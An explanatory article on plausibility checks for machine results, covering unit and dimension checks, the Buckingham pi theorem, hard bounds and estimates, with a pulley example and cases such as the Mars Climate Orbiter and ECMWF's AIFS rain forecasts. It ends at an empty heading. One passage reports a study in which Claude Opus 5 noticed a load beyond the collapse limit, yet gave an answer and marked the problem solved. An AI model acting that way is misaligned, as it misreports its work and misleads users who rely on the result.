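# Plausibility checks on machine results: units, size, symmetry, known limits and conservation laws

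## What a plausibility check is and what it can rule out

A plausibility check, or sanity check, is a quick test of whether a result could be right. The person checking picks a condition that any correct answer must meet and sees whether the result meets it, without retracing the original work. Suppose a program returns 29,890 for 61 × 49. Since 60 × 50 is 3,000, the correct answer must be near 3,000, so 29,890 is wrong. A wrong answer can still pass such tests. If the program returns 2,979, the size is about right and so is the last digit, because 1 × 9 ends in 9, but the correct answer is 2,989.

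A plausibility check tests a necessary condition, which every correct answer meets and some wrong answers may meet too. Failing the check therefore counts against a result, but passing it does not show that the result is correct. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Sensemaking of physics equations* with the pendulum, which swings back and forth in a time T = 2π√(l/g), where l is its length and g the acceleration of free fall. All bodies fall equally fast, so the mass of the bob should not matter, and a longer string should mean a slower swing. The formula meets both expectations, but it would also meet them with 5, or any other positive number, in place of 2π. The two expectations rule out every formula that contains the mass or makes a longer pendulum swing faster, but they cannot confirm the 2π.

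Hofmann and colleagues add that the expectation has to come from somewhere other than the formula under test, since an expectation taken from the formula will always agree with it.

### Slower ways of testing a result

Re-derivation means working the result out again, preferably by another route. It can catch almost anything short of a mistake in the question, but it takes about as much work as the first derivation. Replication means running a study again on fresh data. When the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated a set of studies in 2015, only 36% gave a statistically significant result the second time, according to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026). Plausibility checks would probably have missed many of the others, because a study can report a plausible size for an effect that does not exist.

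Comparing a result with experiment can show that someone solved the wrong problem. For example, a formula for a frictionless slope may be correct but useless for a slope covered in gravel.

A plausibility check takes minutes, sometimes seconds. People run it first, to decide which results deserve the slower treatment.

### Terms

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, time, mass, or a combination like length divided by time. A unit is an agreed amount used to measure a dimension. Metres and feet are both units of length, so converting between them changes the number but not the length itself.

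A symmetry is a change to the problem that must either leave the answer the same or alter it in a known way. The gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses, so swapping the bodies doesn't change the force. A formula that gave a different force after the swap would be wrong.

A known limit is a special or extreme case for which people already know the right answer. Hofmann and colleagues use the example of a block sliding down a slope with acceleration g(sin α − μ cos α), where α is the tilt and μ is the coefficient of friction. At 90° the block no longer presses on the slope, so it falls freely and the formula should give g, which it does. The formula also gives a number at 27°, but nobody knows independently what that number should be, so calculating it doesn't test the formula. Choosing an informative case takes training.

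A conserved quantity is a total, such as energy or mass, that can change only through a stated flow in or out. A residual is the amount by which a result misses a condition that it should satisfy exactly. If a program simulates a frictionless swing that starts with 2.000 joules of energy and has 2.013 joules a minute later, the residual is 0.013 joules. Simulations round their numbers and advance in finite time steps, so residuals are seldom exactly zero, and someone has to decide how large a residual to accept.

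The catch rate of a check is the share of wrong results that it rejects. Its false alarm rate is the share of correct results that it rejects. Suppose a program answers 200 exercises and gets 40 wrong. If the check rejects 30 of those 40, its catch rate is 75%. If it also rejects 8 of the 160 correct answers, its false alarm rate is 5%. The catch rate depends on the errors as much as on the check. For example, the last-digit test that accepted 2,979 would have rejected 2,988.

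In theory, a plausibility check should never raise a false alarm, since a correct answer meets every necessary condition. In practice, people set tolerances too tight, and sometimes they take a condition for necessary when it isn't. A recent example of the second mistake comes from particle physics, where physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to compute how likely a given collision is. Gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, each have a helicity, plus or minus, which describes their spin along their path. Many physicists presumed that when only one gluon is minus, the amplitude is zero at the simplest level of calculation. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard argument relies on a mathematical choice that isn't available when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way. This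 arrangement needs complex momenta or a spacetime with two time directions, so an ordinary collision cannot produce it. Anyone who had required the new formula to give zero would have rejected a proven result.

GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI language model, conjectured that formula, and a second OpenAI model proved it. The five authors, one of whom signs for OpenAI, report checking it by hand against a step-by-step recursion. That check is a re-derivation, because the recursion is equivalent to the full calculation. Separately, they list conditions that any such amplitude must meet, including two symmetries and a known limit. Moving the first gluon to the end of the list must leave the amplitude unchanged, and reversing the list must change at most its sign. When one gluon's energy shrinks to zero, the amplitude must turn into a simple factor times the amplitude for one gluon fewer. It is not obvious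 from the formula that it meets these conditions, so they were a real test.

### What machines hand over

A machine's result may be a formula, like the one for gluons, or a single number. It may be a simulated trajectory, which is a long table of positions and speeds at successive moments, or a forecast, such as tomorrow's rainfall. It may also be an equation that a program found by searching through candidate expressions for a good fit to data. These results differ in how much a checker can test. Anyone can test a formula on cases with known answers, but a bare number has little to check beyond its unit and size. A trajectory has thousands of rows across which a total should stay constant. A discovered equation may fit its data very well but have no derivation to check.

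There is a lot of machine output to check. Submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and mathematics, rose from 248,823 in 2024 to 284,486 in 2025, and those to the publisher Springer Nature grew by more than 30% to 3.1 million. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites these figures to motivate an economic model of peer review. They don't separate machine work from the rest, but the paper also cites an estimate that manuscript output rose by 24 to 89% after researchers adopted language models. Reviewers have not kept pace. In one large submission system, invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024.

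In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that claim full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls this industrial pollution and describes the proofs as dense and unreadable. The paper is a polemic. DeMillo and Lipton, both computer scientists, have argued for nearly fifty years that a proof has to pass through many human minds before it counts as knowledge, and their complaint would stand even if every proof were correct.

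Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and time. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that this effort worked as a rough filter, and that AI has weakened it without making verification comparably easier. Good writing has also become a poor guide to a paper's quality. Achim cites a finding that among manuscripts written with a language model's help, more sophisticated writing goes with lower odds of publication, the reverse of the pattern in manuscripts that people wrote alone. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, also warns of fluent text that hides weak reasoning. A units check avoids this problem because it depends only on the symbols, not on the prose around them.

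Sometimes a person cannot follow the reasoning behind a result. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic found with its model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program can verify every logical step. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code and declared full confidence in the proof. Unlike a plausibility check, this verification covers the whole proof, but most of science cannot use it because, as Ma points out, there is no formal proof to check. A verified result may also be one that nobody understands. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) compares such findings to an archive, correct but not yet part of what people know how to explain.

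The answers have since become much better. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports on a set of unpublished theoretical physics problems, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%. A Sky News Arabia article, *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, describes a test in which an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems. In some cases the experts disagreed with the model, rechecked their own steps and found that the mistake was theirs, so an answer key can also cause false alarms. The same article describes two chatbots that drafted a physics paper in hours, which people then spent weeks checking.

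Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* that language models can produce answers that look mathematically correct but break a conservation law, violate a symmetry or use inconsistent units. Part of their evidence comes from older models, so such errors are probably rarer now. But a model that is right 90% of the time still gives wrong answers, and they read as smoothly as the correct ones.

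### Two weights on a pulley

This problem from first-year mechanics is short enough to follow in full but leaves room for believable mistakes. A string runs over a pulley, with masses m1 and m2 hanging from its ends. George Atwood devised this machine in the eighteenth century to test the laws of motion. The pulley has radius R and moment of inertia I, which measures how hard it is to set spinning. The task is to find the acceleration a, which is positive when m1 accelerates downward.

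Gravity pulls m1 down with force m1g and the string pulls it up with tension T1, so m1g − T1 = m1a. On the other side, T2 − m2g = m2a. The tensions differ because something has to turn the pulley. Their difference times R is the turning force, which must equal I times the angular acceleration a/R, and that gives T1 − T2 = Ia/R². Adding the three equations removes both tensions:

a = (m1 − m2)g / (m1 + m2 + I/R²)

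The pulley behaves like an extra mass of I/R² that accelerates with the weights but is not pulled by gravity. With m1 = 3 kg, m2 = 2 kg, I = 0.01 kg·m², R = 0.1 m and g = 9.81 m/s², I/R² is 1 kg, the denominator m1 + m2 + I/R² is 6 kg, and a = 1.635 m/s². The string tension is 24.5 N on the heavier side and 22.9 N on the lighter side.

Lemos (2017), in *Atwood's machine with a massive string*, derives the same formula from a Lagrangian, a method that starts from energies instead of forces. Durian, Kroll and Mele (2020), in *Resolving Tensions Surrounding Massive Pulleys*, give the matching result for a solid disc, whose moment of inertia is half its mass times R², and note that it follows from energy conservation alone. If the pulley in the example were a solid disc, its mass would be 2 kg.

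All this assumes a string that weighs nothing, does not stretch and does not slip, and an axle without friction. Lemos calculates that with weights of 200 and 100 grams and a 4-metre rope at 20 grams per metre, the larger weight finishes its run in 1.2 seconds, where the textbook formula gives 1.1. The formula is correct for the problem as stated, so no plausibility check on it will reveal that the real string is heavy. Timing the run might, though Lemos thinks it would take a careful set-up to detect a gap of 8%.

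Suppose a machine is asked for the acceleration and returns one of four faulty formulas. Each has the correct numerator, (m1 − m2)g, but the wrong denominator.

| Version | Denominator | The slip | a with the same figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | m1 + m2 + I/R² | none | 1.635 m/s² |
| A | m1 + m2 + I | leaves out the division by R² | 1.958 m/s² |
| B | m1 + m2 − I/R² | subtracts the pulley's term | 2.453 m/s² |
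| C | m1 + m2 + I/(2R²) | halves the pulley's term | 1.784 m/s² |
| D | m1 + 2·m2 + I/R² | counts the second weight twice | 1.226 m/s² |

These mistakes are invented, not taken from a model's output, but each is easy to make. C, for example, results from applying a solid disc's factor of one half to an I that already includes it.

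## Checking units and dimensions

A dimension check looks for mistakes such as adding a mass to a length, which is meaningless and makes a formula wrong whatever numbers go into it. It needs only the formula and the meaning of each symbol, so it is one of the easiest checks on a derived formula and usually the first.

Checking units works because a correct law has to hold whichever units people choose. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every length by 100 and every area by 10,000, and leaves every mass unchanged. If a formula adds a length to an area, its terms grow by different factors, so an equation that balanced in metres stops balancing in centimetres.

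The check starts by writing each quantity as a list of three exponents, for mass, length and time. A speed is a length divided by a time, so its list is (0, 1, −1). An acceleration is (0, 1, −2), and a force, which is a mass times an acceleration, is (1, 1, −2). Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. Squaring a quantity doubles each exponent, and taking its square root halves each one. Pure numbers such as 2 or π have the list (0, 0, 0). Problems that involve heat or electricity need a fourth entry, for temperature or electric current.

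The next step is to go through the formula. All terms of a sum must have the same list, and so must both sides of an equation. The argument of an exponential, a logarithm or a sine must have the list (0, 0, 0). This follows from the rule for sums, because e^x = 1 + x + x²/2 + …, and if x were a time, the series would add a time to a pure number. The excess heat of a cup of coffee can therefore fall off as e^(−t/τ), where τ is a fixed time, but not as e^(−t).

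Logarithms can cause false alarms in dimension checks. The expression ln p1 − ln p2 is valid when p1 and p2 are pressures, because it equals ln(p1/p2), the logarithm of a pure number. A program that tested each logarithm separately would reject it because pressures have units.

### The pulley formulas

These are the lists for the pulley example.

| Quantity | Mass | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
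| masses m1, m2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| accelerations a, g | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| radius R | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| moment of inertia I | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the correct formula, the pulley's term I/R² has the list (1, 2, 0) − 2(0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0). This is a mass, so the term can be added to m1 and m2 in the denominator. The numerator (m1 − m2)g has the list (1, 1, −2). Dividing it by a mass gives (0, 1, −2), which is an acceleration, as required.

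Version A doesn't divide I by R² in the denominator, so it adds (1, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 0) and the check rejects it. Version B subtracts I/R², version C halves it and version D doubles m2. These changes don't alter any list of exponents, so all three versions pass.

The check also works on a program whose formula is hidden, as long as someone can run it twice in different units. In centimetres, I is 100 kg·cm², R is 10 cm and g is 981 cm/s². The correct formula then gives 163.5 cm/s², the same acceleration as 1.635 m/s². Version A gives 9.34 cm/s², or 0.093 m/s², although it gave 1.958 m/s² in metres. A checker who saw only the 1.958 m/s² would have found nothing wrong, since the unit is right for an acceleration.

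### The Buckingham pi theorem

The same lists can show what form an answer must take before anyone derives it. The Buckingham pi theorem states that any physically meaningful relation among n quantities can be rewritten as a relation among n − k dimensionless groups. Here k is the number of independent dimensions among the quantities, which is usually the number of entries in each list.

The pulley problem has six quantities (a, g, m1, m2, I and R) and three dimensions, so there are three groups. To find them, multiply unknown powers of the six quantities together and require every exponent to cancel. Time appears only in a and g, so they must enter as a/g. Length then remains only in I and R, so they must enter as I/R². That leaves three masses, m1, m2 and I/R², which make two ratios. The result is

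a/g = f(m2/m1, I/(m1R²))

where f is a function that dimensions cannot determine. Writing x for m2/m1 and y for I/(m1R²), the correct formula is f = (1 − x)/(1 + x + y). With the figures used before, x is 2/3 and y is 1/3, so a/g is 1/6 and a is 1.635 m/s². Versions B, C and D are also functions of x and y, with denominators 1 + x − y, 1 + x + y/2 and 1 + 2x + y. Version A cannot be written this way because an R is left over.

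This saves a lot of testing. Tabulating a for ten values each of g, m1, m2, I and R would take 100,000 runs, compared with 100 for ten values each of x and y.

The theorem assumes that the list of quantities is complete. Sometimes a missing quantity can be detected from the dimensions of the others. If someone forgot g in the pulley problem, the acceleration a would be the only quantity containing time, nothing could cancel it, and no formula for a would be possible. Sometimes the dimensions also show that a quantity doesn't belong. In the pendulum problem, the mass of the bob is the only quantity containing mass, so the swing time T cannot depend on it and must be some constant times √(l/g). But a dimensional check would not show that someone had left out the mass of the pulley's string, because including it only adds another mass ratio.

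The groups are also not unique. I/(m2R²) would serve as well as I/(m1R²), and the theorem doesn't determine which groups matter. Cheng, Zhang and He (2026), in *AI Buckingham*, used data to find which ones matter for a conducting fluid that flows through a square duct in a magnetic field. The flow has six input quantities and four dimensions, one of them electric current, so there are two groups. A search over 483 simulated flows found that a single group predicted the scaled speed about as well as two. In that group the fluid's resistivity had an exponent of 0.003 and the magnetic field one of −0.005. The magnetic field therefore hardly affected the scaled speed over the simulated range, which could not have been learned from dimensions alone.

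The French mathematician Joseph Fourier wrote in 1822 that the terms of a physical equation must have the same dimensions. In 1877 the English physicist Lord Rayleigh turned this into a method, which assumes that the unknown is a product of powers and solves for the exponents. Joseph Bertrand proved a first version of the Buckingham Π theorem in 1878, and Aimé Vaschy and others generalised it. The theorem is named after Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, who published his account in 1914 and used the symbol Π for the dimensionless groups.

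### Errors that pass

A dimensional check misses any mistake inside the function f, including wrong signs and wrong pure numbers, as in B, C and D, and missing terms of the right dimension. For example, dropping I/R² gives (m1 − m2)g/(m1 + m2), which is correct for a massless pulley. For a pulley with mass, it gives the wrong acceleration, 1.962 m/s².

A dimensional check also misses mix-ups between quantities of the same dimension. If someone uses the pulley's diameter as its radius, the pulley's term falls to a quarter of its size and a comes out as 1.869 m/s². Torque (turning force) and energy both have the list (1, 2, −2), so an equation that sets the torque on the pulley equal to its energy of rotation passes the check but is physically wrong. The check also misses errors in angle units, because angles are pure numbers in any unit. Most programming languages take angles in radians, so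 a program that computes the sine of 30 degrees as sin(30) gets −0.99 instead of 0.5.

Equations that a program finds by fitting data have another weakness, which is their fitted constants. Suppose all the data come from one pulley with a radius of 0.1 m, and the program returns

a = (m1 − m2)g / (m1 + m2 + 100·I)

This is exactly right for that pulley, since 1/R² is 100 per square metre. The formula fails the check if 100 is a pure number and passes if 100 may have dimensions. But a checker who lets every fitted constant have whatever dimensions it needs will pass almost any formula. It is more useful to ask which quantity is hidden in the constant. Here it must be a length of 0.1 m, which is the pulley's radius.

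Theoretical physicists often weaken the check on purpose by setting the speed of light c and the reduced Planck constant ħ, which fixes the scale of quantum effects, equal to 1, so that neither appears in the equations. Since c is a length divided by a time, setting it to 1 makes lengths and times the same kind of quantity. Setting ħ to 1 as well makes a mass the same kind of quantity as an inverse length. The exponents of mass, length and time then combine into one, the mass exponent minus the length exponent minus the time exponent.

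In that system a mass has exponent 1, but so do an energy, a momentum and an acceleration, so a pulley formula with m1 + m2 + g in the denominator would pass the check. Putting the constants back turns the extra term into ħg/c³, a mass of about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁹ kg. This term has the correct dimension but does not belong in a pulley problem. Version A would still fail in these units, because a moment of inertia has exponent −1. It would pass if the solver had set R to 1 at the start, since A and the correct formula would then be identical.

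The check rejects one of the four faulty pulley formulas, but these are invented examples, so the 25% catch rate doesn't show how often the check would catch errors in practice.

### Dimension errors and unit errors

A formula can be dimensionally correct and still receive a number in the wrong unit. In the pulley problem, someone might enter the radius as 10, because the drawing gives it in centimetres, while keeping I in kg·m². The pulley's term then shrinks from 1 kg to 0.0001 kg, and the correct formula returns the wrong acceleration, 1.962 m/s².

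A units error destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA spacecraft, in September 1999. The craft steadied itself with spinning wheels, and when these had built up too much momentum, it slowed them down and fired its thrusters to compensate. According to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), the craft sent data after each firing to software on the ground, which calculated its new position. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a file in which the ground software recorded the effect of the thrusters in English units instead of the metric units the specification required.

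The quantity was impulse, a force multiplied by the time it acts. Pound-force seconds and newton-seconds both measure impulse, so they have the same list, (1, 1, −1), and the navigation equations would have passed a dimension check. But one pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so a burn of 10 newton-seconds appeared as 2.25 in the file, which the navigators' software read as 2.25 newton-seconds. The craft reached Mars about 170 km too close to the surface, where NASA believes the atmosphere destroyed it.

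Carrying the unit with every number and converting wherever units differ prevents this sort of error. Checking the size of the results can also reveal it. Mars Climate Orbiter was meant to pass 226 km above the surface, but in the week before arrival the navigators' estimates had dropped to between 150 and 170 km. *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that navigated the craft, quotes Edward Weiler, then NASA's head of space science. He blamed the checks that failed to detect the error more than the error itself.

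### Deciding what a symbol stands for

Computers can add and compare the lists, and programmers have built this into code libraries and even proof software. But someone still has to write the lists, which requires knowing what each symbol means. Suppose a checker mistakes I for a mass in the pulley problem, perhaps because it stands next to two masses in version A. Version A then wrongly passes, and the correct formula wrongly fails because it seems to add a mass divided by an area to two masses.

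Cheng and colleagues give this job to a language model. Their system, AI Buckingham, finds dimensionless groups from a plain-language description of a problem and a table of data. The model reads both and proposes a meaning and a list of exponents for each quantity. A search program then looks up each quantity in a collection of 247 definitions, which they compiled from the literature with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The search uses the name, the proposed meaning and the context, but not the proposed exponents, so wrong exponents cannot bias it towards a definition that matches them. The language model compares its proposal with the definitions it receives and revises the proposal if they conflict. Once the model accepts the lists, an ordinary algebra program computes the groups.

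The test of this step used ten physics problems and three small OpenAI models. Each problem came in two wordings, one of which replaced the name of a quantity with a description, and each model tried each wording ten times, for a total of 200 attempts per model. GPT-5 mini reviewed every answer against the definitions, and a model whose answer failed the review could revise it once. An attempt counted as a success only if all the quantities and exponents were right and the answer passed the review.

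| Model that wrote the lists | Successes before revision | Successes after revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 164 of 200 | 194 of 200 |
| GPT-5 mini | 193 of 200 | 197 of 200 |

Some models misidentified quantities, and some gave them the wrong exponents. GPT-4o mini, which also returned malformed answers, mistook a temperature difference for a time, presumably because both use the letter T, and left temperature out of the exponents for specific heat capacity. GPT-4.1 mini mainly made errors on electromagnetic and derived quantities. In one problem about air flow, M stood for the square of a speed integrated over a distance. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini either left out the factor of length from the integration or included a mass dimension that M doesn't have. Both models failed all 20 attempts at that problem and succeeded on all 20 after revision.

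GPT-5 mini, the best of the three, once read the symbol η in the magnetic duct problem as magnetic diffusivity instead of electrical resistivity. The retrieved definitions led to a correction. Without the correction, the magnetic field would have been the only quantity with electric current in its dimensions. With nothing to cancel the current, the algebra program would have dropped the magnetic field from every group and reported no error.

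Every revision followed a review against the definitions, so the test doesn't show how many of the gains a second try alone would have produced. For GPT-4o mini, the advice also came from a stronger model. The ten problems are mostly established ones from fields that the 247 definitions cover, so results might be worse for unusual quantities. The check also raised false alarms. In a problem about rough surfaces, every first list of exponents was correct, but six of the 60 attempts failed because the reviewer's corrections or citations were inconsistent.

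Similar errors occur in software outside physics. The security company Trail of Bits audits smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. The kinds of quantity in these programs are tokens, shares, prices and seconds, and adding an amount of one token to an amount of another is as wrong as adding a kilogram to a metre. Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* (2026) introduces a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find such errors.

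The tool works in four stages. The model first lists the units used in the program. It then adds comments to the code giving each value's unit and the number of decimal places in which the program stores it. Recording the decimal places lets the tool also catch errors like the Mars orbiter's, since a price stored with 18 decimal places clashes with one stored with 6. Third, the model carries these notes through to every function that uses the values, and finally it looks for mismatches. According to a note in the code of Balancer v3, an exchange for digital tokens, multiplying one price difference by a pure number and dividing by another price difference gives a pure number. If a programmer swapped the two prices in one of the differences, the sign would be wrong but the units would still match.

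Trail of Bits tested the tool on unit errors that its auditors had found in several unpublished audits, with ten runs on each program. The tool found 93% of these errors on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A plain request to the model to find the bugs found 50%, with a standard deviation of 20. The post gives no false alarm rate, and a tool that flagged every line would catch 100%. The company tested its own product on private material, so nobody outside can repeat the test. Still, the large gap suggests that writing the units down first helps the model a good deal.

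The post describes the final comparison as mechanical, but in the tool's instructions, Trail of Bits' *Dimensional Analysis*, a language model does this step too, working from a validator prompt. So the comparison can go wrong in ways that a program comparing lists would not.

A more serious weakness is that the units may come from the code being checked. When a unit is uncertain, Trail of Bits instructs the model to make its best guess and flag the doubt in the final report, and the third stage may repair notes that don't fit together. Both steps rely largely on clues in the code. If the model infers a variable's unit from how a faulty line uses it, its note will agree with that line and hide the mismatch. AI Buckingham's definitions come from outside the problem, which gives some protection. Trail of Bits doesn't claim that its tool finds every dimensional error, and asks users to report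 any that the tool misses.

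## Checking size: rough estimates and hard bounds

The thruster figures that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter had the right dimension but were too small by a factor of 4.45. A size check compares a result with either a rough estimate of what it should be or a hard bound that no correct answer can cross. Examples of hard bounds are that a probability cannot exceed 1, rainfall cannot be negative, and no signal can travel faster than light.

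A result that breaks a hard bound is wrong, provided the bound applies, but a result far from an estimate is only suspect, because the estimate may be wrong.

### Hard bounds

Once someone has thought of a hard bound, anyone can apply it to every new result. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, has a short list of bounds that rule out negative temperatures in kelvin, efficiencies above 1, speeds above that of light, and steady flows in which more fluid leaves than enters.

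The list also includes the Carnot limit, the highest efficiency any heat engine can reach. It equals 1 − Tc/Th, where Th and Tc are the temperatures, in kelvin, of the engine's hot and cold sides. An engine that works between 500 K and 300 K can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of its heat into work. If a program reports 55%, the answer passes a check against 100% but exceeds the Carnot limit, so it is wrong. Bounds closer to the true answer catch more errors.

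The benchmark deducts only 10% of the score when a solution breaks one of these laws. That may be fair when the reasoning was mostly sound, but anyone who needs the number should discard the answer.

A hard bound raises false alarms when someone applies it to the wrong quantity. A heat pump can deliver three joules of heat for each joule of electricity because it moves heat in from outdoors, so a rule against "efficiencies" above 100% would reject a correct figure. A probability can't exceed 1, but a probability density can. If a bus is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next half-hour, the density is 2 per hour.

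Some bounds must be calculated for each case. For example, the load at which a steel beam collapses depends on its dimensions and supports. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 language models problems about beams and spinning disks. In some problems the load or speed was beyond the point of collapse or bursting, so at least one of the requested quantities did not exist. Claude Opus 5 calculated the limits almost exactly when asked for them separately, but it rejected only one of 20 impossible beam problems. In one reply it noted that the load exceeded the collapse load by 30%, then gave an answer anyway and marked the problem as solved.

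When Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs in a new set and none of the 40 possible ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs they received as full problems, with no false alarms, so they didn't need the separate question. But with an unfamiliar model, it is safer to ask about the bound separately than to assume the model applied it.

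Even a hard bound depends on the precision of its inputs. In the main test, every impossible beam within 3% of its collapse load could have been possible if the printed figures were rounded. A checker who doesn't know how exact the inputs are should allow for rounding before rejecting a result barely over the limit.

### Making an estimate

The checker should make the estimate before looking at the machine's answer, because people who have already seen a number tend to land near it, which makes the comparison worthless. To make the estimate, the checker splits the quantity into factors that are easier to judge and gives each one a low and a high value. Multiplying or dividing the factors gives the estimate, and combining their ranges shows how far off it might be. Before looking at the answer, the checker also decides how large a gap will count as a failure.

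For example, *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample question from Science Olympiad, a school competition: how many pennies would it take to cover Pennsylvania? The paper gives a reference answer of 10¹³. Pennsylvania is about 450 km long and 250 km wide, so its area is about 1.1 × 10¹¹ m². A penny is about 2 cm across, so it takes up a square of 4 × 10⁻⁴ m². Dividing the state's area by the square's gives 2.8 × 10¹⁴ pennies.

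If the length is anywhere from 350 to 550 km and the width from 200 to 300 km, the number of pennies lies between 1.8 × 10¹⁴ and 4.1 × 10¹⁴. The reference answer of 10¹³ is 28 times too small, so it fails if a tenfold gap counts as a failure. For it to be right, each penny would have to be about 11 cm wide, so the mistake is in the answer key.

Combining all the low values, and then all the high values, gives the widest possible range. With many factors this range is too wide, since the errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If n independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of f, the combined uncertainty is typically about f raised to the power √n. For four factors that are each uncertain by a factor of 2, that is 2² = 4, compared with 2⁴ = 16 if all the errors point the same way.

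A tenfold gap would have missed the orbiter's factor of 4.45. A threefold gap would have caught it, but would also reject a correct answer whenever the estimate was off by more than a factor of three.

Estimates are harder to write down in advance than hard bounds because they require knowledge of typical values, such as the width of a penny, and the values needed change from one problem to the next.

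An answer can also have a believable size but no basis. Hofmann and colleagues recall an experiment in which primary school children were told that a captain's boat carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked the captain's age. Most combined the two numbers, and adding them gives 36, a reasonable age for a captain.

### Size checks on the pulley

In the pulley problem, a massless pulley would give an acceleration of 1.962 m/s². A real pulley resists turning, which can only reduce the acceleration, and the heavier weight must still go down. The correct answer therefore lies between 0 and 1.962 m/s². This is a hard bound, but only for these weights.

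Version B gives 2.453 m/s² and fails. It subtracts the pulley's term instead of adding it, so it would break the bound however light the pulley was. A rough estimate alone would have missed this error, because 2.453 is only 25% above 1.962. Versions C and D pass, at 1.784 and 1.226 m/s². Version A also passes, at 1.958 m/s², but it had already failed the dimension check.

Knowing the pulley's mass would narrow the range, but the problem doesn't state it, so the checker would have to find it out. Suppose the pulley weighs 2 kg and none of this mass is further from the axle than the string. Then I cannot exceed 2 kg × R², so the pulley's term cannot exceed 2 kg and the acceleration cannot be less than 9.81/7 = 1.401 m/s². Version D would fail this test, but C would still pass.

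A wrong input can also give an answer of the wrong size. Suppose someone uses the correct formula but enters I as 100,000, its value in g·cm², and leaves everything else in kilograms and metres. The pulley's term becomes 10,000,000 kg and the acceleration drops to about 10⁻⁶ m/s². The formula still passes the dimension check, and the answer still satisfies the bound because it lies between 0 and 1.962 m/s².

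An estimate catches this error. A pulley 20 cm across weighs perhaps a kilogram or two, about as much as the weights, so the acceleration should be somewhat below 1.962 m/s², not a millionth of that. At 10⁻⁶ m/s² the weights would take about 24 minutes to move one metre from rest, compared with about one second at the correct acceleration.

Errors of a factor of two usually get past both checks. Half the correct acceleration, 0.818 m/s², lies inside the bound and well within a factor of ten of the estimate. Twice the correct acceleration, 3.27 m/s², breaks the bound, but only because the true answer happens to be close to it. Writing the energy of a moving car as mv² instead of ½mv² also gives a believable size and the right units.

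### Negative rain in a weather forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the forecasting model AIFS, which learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, report that an earlier version broke two hard bounds on rain. It often forecast negative rain, and it also forecast more convective rain, the kind that falls from rising warm air, than total rain, which includes it.

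The usual repair is to replace negative values with zero after the forecast. FuXi, another machine-learned weather model, does this, and the rain map in its paper shows no negative values. But the map still shows too much light rain, a fault the old AIFS shared, so replacing the negative values hides the underlying problem without fixing it.

ECMWF instead built the bounds into the model's last layer and trained the model with them in place. For total rain, the layer replaces any negative number with zero. For convective rain, the model predicts a fraction between 0 and 1, which the layer multiplies by the total.

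The bound also reduced the light rain. Training corrects each forecast in proportion to its error, so when the old model forecast −0.2 mm for a dry place, training pushed the number up by as much as when the model forecast 0.25 mm and 0.45 mm fell. As a result, many forecasts for dry places rose above zero and became drizzle. With the bound, a negative number counts as zero, which is a perfect forecast for a dry place, so training doesn't change it.

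Moldovan and colleagues compared the model with and without the bound in one five-day forecast. About 60% of the points on the map had light rain without the bound, compared with about 40% with it. The share of dry or negative points was about 10% without the bound and 30% with it. Most of the errors were therefore positive values. A check for negative rain would have revealed that something was wrong, but it would have missed the false drizzle.

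The new version's rain forecasts scored up to 12% better than the old version's and were about as good as old forecasts made a day closer to the event. ECMWF had also added training data and made other changes, so the researchers retrained the new version without the rain bound. Over the summer of 2023, this retrained version did about as well as the old one, which suggests that the bound produced most of the gain.

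ECMWF's new model, released in August 2025, still forecasts more than 10 mm of rain in a day too rarely. Because it cannot output negative rain, checking for negative rain can no longer reveal an error. AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF's key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* reports an upgrade to version two.

### How well people and models estimate

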